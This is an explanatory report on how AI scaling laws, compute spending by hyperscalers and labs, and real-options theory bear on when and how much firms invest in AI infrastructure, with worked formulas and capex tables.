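# How belief in predictable scaling returns shapes AI investment races and safety spending

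## Scaling laws and the money spent on them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. They do so partly because of research on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the compute used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to many small, cheap training runs and use them to estimate how well an expensive run will perform before anyone pays for it. How far companies and their financiers trust these estimates affects when they invest, how much they build and how much effort they put into making the systems safe.

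### What the formulas predict

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions. During training, the model is fed a great deal of text in batches, and after each batch the parameters are shifted slightly so that the tokens that really came next would have received higher probabilities. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. No model can reach a loss of zero, because the earlier words of a text never fully determine the later ones.

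A training run takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a large model that sees little text and a smaller one that sees more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best choice. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

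L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute can shrink the two penalties but not E, so the sum of the penalties is called the reducible loss.

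Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, the model after which the formula is usually named, to test their result. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, for a reducible loss of 0.25 and a total loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, the product of N and D can rise tenfold, and loss falls most if the model is about 2.8 times as large and the training text about 3.5 times as long. Each penalty, and so the reducible loss, then falls by about 30%, which lowers the total from 1.94 to 1.86. A loss of 1.94 means the same uncertainty as a choice among 6.9 equally likely next tokens. At 1.86 the number is 6.4, and at the formula's floor it is 5.4.

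The next tenfold increase in compute removes another 30% of the reducible loss that is left. A hundred times the compute therefore leaves about half of the original reducible loss, and a thousand times leaves about a third. The returns are regular but diminish steeply, because each further 30% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had earlier fitted a simpler curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If developers use compute (C) efficiently, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the whole loss by about 11%. The curve has no floor, although they recognised that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. Given ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues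 recommend increasing both in roughly equal proportion.

Much of this disagreement came from how the experiments were run. Training normally takes smaller steps as it goes on, and the schedule for shrinking them works best when it matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated losses partway through as the results of shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. To test the matter directly, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. The new model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

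The Chinchilla formula corrected the earlier one and is still a standard reference, but it extrapolates less well than its reputation suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its errors grow as the gap widens between the small runs used for fitting and the large run being forecast. This matters to developers because they use such forecasts to decide whether to pay for a large run. Hoffmann's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter has also become dated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more text than the recipe recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run.

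Predictable returns do not necessarily favour the biggest spender. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a Chinchilla-type curve to compare a developer whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The gap in loss between them widens at first, then narrows, because extra compute reduces the big spender's loss by less and less. By their formula, the gap is widest a little over three years after the start, or after about ten years with the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues. The value of a lead in compute therefore depends heavily on this exponent, which the Chinchilla and Kaplan teams estimated quite differently. Gundlach and colleagues limit their claim to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text, and they are unsure whether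 it holds for models that learn from data they generate themselves.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs that train the most capable models, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips but also use them for other purposes.

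Hyperscalers, very large cloud companies with data centres around the world, own most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Specialist cloud firms, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, also own AI chips, which they install in data centres and rent out, sometimes to hyperscalers.

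Banks, insurers and private-credit funds also lend money for AI infrastructure, as Anthropic's expansion shows. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much debt behind the project. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy racks of Google's AI processors and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments service the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which ships the processors, has promised to cover much of the possible loss on $30 billion of this debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%. A further $15.2 billion of loans pays for five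 data centres, and Google has conditionally agreed to support the rent.

Lenders in such a deal need the rent to be paid, and a supplier with a long record to cover it if it isn't. They don't need an opinion about power laws, so the lab gets funding from investors who don't have to be as confident in its growth as it is.

Some firms play several of these parts at once. Amazon, for example, is both a supplier to Anthropic and a part-owner of it. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, while Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. The labs are also beginning to build their own capacity. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share prospectus on its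 plans for dedicated data centres, which the company expects will raise its capital spending significantly.

### How much they spend

AI investment is usually measured by capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected capex figures for the five largest US builders from company filings and forecasts to calibrate a model of productivity booms. The last column below gives the companies' own guidance as of September and October 2026.

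| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 810–835 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the guidance for the first four companies, and *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) gives Oracle's. Oracle's financial year makes the new total slightly too high for calendar 2026. With Oracle's older figure, which covers the year to May 2026, the total would be $785–805 billion. Either way, the five companies are on course to spend roughly $800 billion, about twice their 2025 spending and five times their 2022 spending.

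Wachter and Wachter put the five-firm total at 0.6% of US gross domestic product in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, rising to 2.4% in 2026 on the June forecast. The later guidance would raise the 2026 figure to about 2.5%. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. These ratios are rough because they compare worldwide spending with American output, and the 2022 figure includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services that had little to do with AI. They also leave out xAI, now part of SpaceX, and four neoclouds, which together added $38 billion in 2025.

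Klein uses national accounts to add up what all American businesses spend on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre construction. The total was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. His figure matches the hyperscalers' share, but the near-doubling is a firmer result than the match, which is partly a coincidence because he counts more firms but only one country.

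Capital expenditure has also followed a trend smooth enough to extrapolate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion. If the trend continues, spending will pass $1 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald also thinks Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone are likely to spend a trillion that year. In the third quarter of 2026 those four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. They once paid for data centres out of surplus cash, but their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was $62 billion over the preceding twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at three of the four.

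The labs' compute bills are growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Adding these bills to the hyperscalers' capex would be a mistake, because the hyperscalers hope to recoup that capex largely from the labs' rent.

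Not all of the money depends on a scaling law. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs that formulas like Chinchilla's describe. Current demand explains much of the building. Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Yet firms also commit money far ahead of any customer. Meta, as Fitzgerald notes, has agreed to lease a data-centre project in Texas from 2028 and one in Louisiana from 2029. Nobody can observe demand for those years yet, so a firm that signs such a lease is relying on a forecast of what models will be able to do by then, and on the assumption that better models will bring in revenue.

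## From lower loss to revenue: what can be predicted

A company that buys compute wants profit, but a scaling law forecasts only loss. Four links connect the two. More compute has to lower loss, lower loss has to make the model better at tasks people care about, the better model has to bring in revenue, and enough of that revenue has to stay with the firm that paid for the compute. If C stands for compute, L for loss, K for capability, R for revenue and Π for profit, the profit from a little more compute is the product of four rates:

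dΠ/dC = dL/dC × dK/dL × dR/dK × dΠ/dR

Scaling laws estimate the first rate. Even if that estimate were perfect, the product would still be uncertain because of the other three. If each could be twice or half its expected value, profit could be eight times the forecast or an eighth of it. The chain is also a simplification, because better algorithms can lower loss without more compute, and further training can raise capability without lowering loss. Both happened on a large scale between 2024 and 2026.

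### Compute to loss

This link has the best forecasting record, but most of the public evidence came from fairly small models, because labs rarely publish the loss of their largest ones. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training ever better predictors of text, and that most other methods merely harness it. His figures therefore describe base models, which have only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which models learn to predict text. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

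Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Several of OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 had a loss of about 0.90, which makes predicting the next token as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The slower rate reduces that number of tokens by 2% a year and the faster one by 14%. The speed-up depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anyone who extended the 2022–2025 trend would have underestimated progress.

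Many people had expected even less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the headlines of late 2024 that declared scaling dead, and the disappointment over GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in February 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against those headlines. He would also like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that chart, the figures don't directly test a scaling law.

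Scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a constant rate, so they would not have predicted such a bend from steady spending. As a rough guide, suppose the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 curve held for OpenAI's code, which nobody has shown. Lowering a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 would then take about 1.6 times as much compute, and lowering it by 0.156 would take about 45 times as much. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, so buying more compute is unlikely to account for the change on its own.

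gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity almost at once. If that is right, the rapid fall is partly a catch-up that can't be repeated, and extending it would be as mistaken as extending the flat stretch before it. Anthropic's loss fits this account fairly well. METR found that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and Techkoll reports that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's unusually flat years.

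Some of the bend may also be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Thezvi (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token even if the model is no better. But that change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the speed-up by itself.

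Anthropic has supplied the best evidence that a model's capabilities depend on more than training compute. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). That is at most about 170 times what Chinchilla needed, and far less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he no longer considers training compute enough to judge what a model can do.

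A lab that keeps its methods fixed can therefore forecast the loss of its next run quite well, and Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool for such forecasts. But an investor's forecast that extrapolates from a lab's past also depends on how quickly the methods will improve, and nobody has a formula for that.

### Loss to capability

Loss once looked like a good summary of what a model could do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve.

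Forecasters learn of such thresholds only after a model has crossed them. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online comment about an early OpenAI model, argued years ago that nothing in the loss figures themselves explained why a model at one value was useful and a model at a slightly higher value was useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI labs, responded similarly to OpenAI's chart, saying in a remark that thezvi quotes that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

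Averages over many questions are easier to forecast. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law directly from training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on common tests. It held as long as they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, and it extrapolated better than the usual method, which predicts loss first and then accuracy from loss. The usual method struggles partly because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. A model may give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong, because the probability of one wrong answer has risen even more.

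These results concern models that have had little training beyond pretraining. Today's models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems over and over and training strengthens whatever led to success. Many of them learn in this way to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Kaplan compared loss with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. He used Anthropic's internal version of the index, and Faisal gives these values for four OpenAI models:

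| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the models were not all tested under the same conditions, so a three-point gap may mean little. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees some minimum level of capability but does not set a maximum.

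*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress happens without any change in loss. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). This suggests that roughly half of the progress did not need a better base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading labs' closed models.

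Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own, but they look different. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how a model's success rate rises with compute. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate, not revenue, R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, while many other choices only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. For one run of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. So the results of reinforcement learning can be predicted over a modest range of compute, on problems similar to the training problems. This is weak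 evidence about a run a hundred times larger, or about work that can't be graded automatically.

The middle of such a curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of compute there brings roughly the same gain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this pattern in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said it held for a wide variety of tasks. He and Khatri's team could both be right until a model nears the ceiling, and a firm whose model is still on the straight part can't easily tell how far away the ceiling is.

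Capability has followed a steadier trend over time than loss, though its pace has also changed. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) breaks the trend down by lab. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because the two labs switched to large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, each lab's progress sped up once and stayed faster, and it would be wrong to expect another doubling every year.

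Loss and capability have since each improved without a matching change in the other. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. On thezvi's reading of the chart, at that point the company's pretraining had still barely improved since GPT-4. When loss then began to fall much faster in 2026, neither this index nor METR's own showed a corresponding acceleration. Techkoll reports that METR researchers tentatively suggest models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so skill at long reasoning can raise test scores even if the base model has hardly changed.

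The measures are another source of error. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Investors can be more confident in the direction and pace of the trend than in any claim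 that a particular model can do a full day's work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own evaluators (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Capability to revenue, and revenue to profit

A model can pass a test without doing work that anyone would pay for. In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents try to fix real software bugs, and automated tests check the fixes. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Customers who have to check and repair the output will pay less than one would expect from the score, and some will wait to buy.

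AI has nonetheless spread faster than the personal computer did, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. The report also finds that use is very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. User numbers are a poor guide to revenue, because many people use free versions and firms take time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

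Revenue has recently beaten simple extrapolation, as loss has. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Extending the 2024 growth rate would have predicted about two-thirds of 2025 revenue. Early in 2026, revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

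Yet growth in the industry's total revenue can speed up even if no company's growth does. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. Suppose one firm starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A forecast for the industry then depends mostly on how long the faster firm can keep its pace. Todd calls this the crucial question, and it can't be answered with a scaling law.

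Falling prices make the last link, from revenue to profit, the hardest to forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His example was the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If a model's price fell steadily at the tenfold rate and its sales volume stayed the same, its total future revenue would equal about five months of revenue at the starting price. The firm must therefore sell far more of it each year, which Altman expects lower prices to allow, or pay to train a better model to replace it.

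Much of this pressure comes from imitation. Competitors can study published methods, hire away staff, or train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one (distillation). Todd thinks prices are probably below the value customers get, because competition from freely available models is so fierce. That is good for customers and may make AI very valuable to society, but the firm that paid for the research doesn't receive the difference.

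The evidence on profits so far is mixed. The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products that customers want. He cited companies surprised by their AI bills and strong rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter. By December, however, Radar Digital reported in a headline that OpenAI's revenue was stagnant and that the company was forecast to burn $45 billion. Both labs had access to similar science and were selling to many of the same customers.

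### Three beliefs about scaling

People who say they believe in scaling may mean that the returns are high, that the returns are predictable, or that the returns go to whoever spends most. Someone can hold any one of these beliefs and reject the other two.

In *Three Observations*, Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that one can apparently spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains". A logarithm alone would be a poor reason to spend exponentially more, because each equal step in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the step before. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, it would be proportional to some power of compute, and that power would determine whether spending ten times as much brought ten times the value. Altman makes the stronger claim that value grows faster than exponentially,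 and therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His investment case depends on this claim, but the claim is about value to society rather than profit, and there is no fitted curve for it comparable to the ones for loss.

Amodei made a similar case in terms of tasks in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). His hypothetical example was a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. He suggested that another tenfold increase in spending might be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD. He is less sure how quickly such ability turns into revenue, which limits how much compute he is willing to buy.

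Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an "age of research", only with bigger computers. He accepted that a hundred times more compute would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. He said companies had liked scaling because it gave them a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody knows in advance which research will work. He expected AI companies to earn enormous revenue even if progress stalled, though perhaps not enormous profits, because they would struggle to set themselves apart from one another. So he expects AI to be worth a great deal, but doubts that further gains, or which companies will capture them, can be predicted.

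Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who previously led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small recent models that beat much larger older ones. She also argues that scaling laws have been much better at predicting pretraining loss than at predicting what models can do. The economist Servaas Storm has similar doubts and forecasts a crash.

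The figures from 2026 are evidence against the view that pretraining could no longer yield large gains. They conflict less with Sutskever's and Hooker's views than they may seem to, since better methods apparently produced much of the improvement and Anthropic needed less compute than outsiders supposed. But labs need a great deal of compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, so a firm could agree with Hooker about training runs and still want more chips.

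The three beliefs call for different investments. High returns can justify a large budget, but committing it early and with borrowed money is justified only if the returns are predictable. If a $10 billion project is certain to bring in $11 billion, the return is low, but a lender could safely finance most of it, and the firm could sign long leases and order chips years ahead. If the project would instead bring in either $40 billion or nothing, with equal probability, the expected revenue is $20 billion, but a lender would have a 50% chance of losing everything. Such a project suits shareholders, who get part of any large gain, and the firm has a reason to begin with a smaller project that might reveal which outcome to expect.

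A firm that believes returns go to the biggest spender has a reason to outspend its rivals, even beyond what the project would be worth on its own. If $20 billion of revenue will go entirely to whichever of two firms spends more, spending $10 billion is useless against a rival who spends $11 billion. If customers will instead divide their money among all firms with nearly equal models, a firm may do better to wait a year, copy what worked and spend $5 billion. Of the three beliefs, the belief that the biggest spender gets the returns has the weakest evidence. OpenAI has been spending more on compute than Anthropic, yet Todd found Anthropic's revenue growing far faster, though from a smaller base. Gundlach and colleagues derived a narrowing gap in loss, which also counts against the belief, at least for models that imitate a fixed body of text. A short lead could still be worth a great deal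 if customers are slow to switch, or if the leading lab can use its best model to build the next one before rivals catch up.

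## The decision to invest now or wait

Even a firm with no rivals has to decide when to buy compute, and a project that looks profitable today may be worth more if the firm waits, because the investment is largely irreversible. A company can't return an AI data centre once it's built, and it can't count on a good resale price, because the chips age quickly and a slump in demand would hit most potential buyers too. A firm that invests now gives up the right to make that investment later. Economists call this right a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which lets its holder buy a share at a set price but doesn't oblige them to.

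A firm benefits from waiting to invest only if what it learns might change its decision. Suppose a project costs $10 billion, and the firm will learn in a year whether the project's income is worth $25 billion or $5 billion, with equal chances. Investing now brings an average gain of $5 billion. If the firm waits, it will invest only after good news, so it has an even chance of gaining $15 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, that chance is worth $6.9 billion today. Waiting is therefore better unless the firm would miss more than $1.9 billion of income in the first year. If the two possible values were $17 billion and $13 billion, the firm would invest either way, and waiting would only delay the same average gain.

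### The investment threshold

Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel solved a more general version of this problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). In the simplest form of their model, the cost I is fixed and the project's value V drifts up and down at random. The firm can invest at any time and does best to invest once V reaches a threshold V*. The threshold depends on the discount rate r, the volatility σ (how much V typically changes in a year) and the cost of delay δ, which is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up for each year it waits. This share equals the discount rate minus the expected growth rate of V.

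A higher threshold means a larger gain, V* − I, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may never get it. In the model, a dollar that the firm will receive when V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^b dollars today, where b is a number greater than one. Raising V* by 1% therefore makes each dollar of gain worth b% less today, while the gain itself grows by V*/(V* − I) percent. At the best threshold these two effects cancel:

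V*/(V* − I) = b, and so V*/I = b/(b − 1)

The number b comes from the other three:

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

If the discount rate and the cost of delay are both 8% and volatility is 50%, b is 0.5 + √0.89, or 1.44. The firm should then invest only when the project is worth at least 3.3 times its cost. The table gives this ratio for other cases, all with an 8% discount rate.

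| Volatility | Cost of delay 4% | Cost of delay 8% | Cost of delay 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With an 8% cost of delay, cutting volatility from 50% to 20% halves the threshold, from 3.3 to 1.6. A firm that trusts its forecasts will therefore approve projects that a firm with the same average forecast but more doubt about it would postpone. Raising the cost of delay to 30% while volatility stays at 50% lowers the threshold by a similar amount. At a discount rate of 8%, a 30% cost of delay means the opportunity shrinks by 22% a year, for example because rivals are taking customers.

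Believing that AI will be worth more every year, by contrast, can be a reason to wait, even though it is also a reason to invest eventually. A firm that expects the project's value to rise by 4% a year has a cost of delay of only 4%, and at 20% volatility it should wait until the project is worth 2.8 times its cost.

A scaling law can reduce only the part of the volatility that comes from uncertainty about the technology. Suppose that uncertainty alone would give a volatility of 30%, and uncertainty about customers alone would give 40%. If the two are independent, the squares of their volatilities add, and total volatility is 50%. A perfect forecast of what models will be able to do would reduce it to 40%. The threshold would fall from 3.3 to 2.6, still well above the 1.6 that goes with a volatility of 20%.

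Lower volatility also makes the opportunity to invest less valuable. If a project is now worth exactly what it costs, the right to invest in it is worth 41% of that cost when volatility is 50%, and 18% when volatility is 20%. Higher volatility makes the right more valuable because the firm can profit from a large rise in the project's value and choose not to invest after a large fall. Predictability therefore brings investment forward but reduces the chance of an enormous gain.

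These numbers are only a rough guide for AI. In the model, a project's value changes smoothly, whereas a new training method or a rival's release can change it suddenly. The modeled project also earns income as soon as the firm pays for it, and the firm learns as much by watching as by spending.

### Time to build and learning by spending

In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found that uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner when projects take time to build. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and costs $2 billion at the start and $8 billion at the end. If it is equally likely to be worth $11 billion or $9 billion, the firm finishes it in both cases and, ignoring interest, breaks even on average. If the possible values are instead $16 billion and $4 billion, the firm gains $6 billion in the good case, but in the bad case it abandons the project and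 loses only the initial $2 billion. Its average gain is $2 billion.

A firm that watches the market for those two years before it starts to build will open two years late. If the delay reduces the value in the good case by 30%, the firm gets $11.2 billion for its $10 billion investment in that case, and waiting gains it only $0.6 billion on average. Greater uncertainty has raised the value of starting early by more than the value of waiting. But this holds only if the firm can stop after spending the first $2 billion. If it must commit the full $10 billion from the first day, starting early again only breaks even on average, and waiting is better.

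Robert Pindyck argued in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993) that the case for waiting depends on the kind of uncertainty. Some uncertainty, such as the future price of materials, resolves while a firm waits. Other uncertainty, such as how much work a project will take, resolves only as the firm does the work, which favours starting, preferably in stages. The earlier $10 billion project, which will bring in either $40 billion or nothing, gains $10 billion on average if the firm commits all the money at once. If a $1 billion pilot would reveal the outcome, the firm could run the pilot first and continue only if the result was good, raising the average gain to $14 billion.

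The small training runs behind a scaling law are a pilot investment, because they provide information about the loss of a large run that nobody could get by waiting. A lab can learn about revenue by selling its current models, without first ordering the data centres it will need in three years.

*Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) models this idea mathematically. An investor buys a project in equal parts without knowing whether it is good or bad, and each purchase immediately reveals more of the project's history. The investor waits to make each purchase until the probability that the project is good rises above some threshold. The early parts are worth buying partly for the information, but the last part is worth buying only for the project's value. Tolonen-Weckström's example is a company takeover, in which the buyer sees information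 missing from the public accounts. A lab renting a first batch of chips would learn less about its future customers than such a buyer learns about the company.

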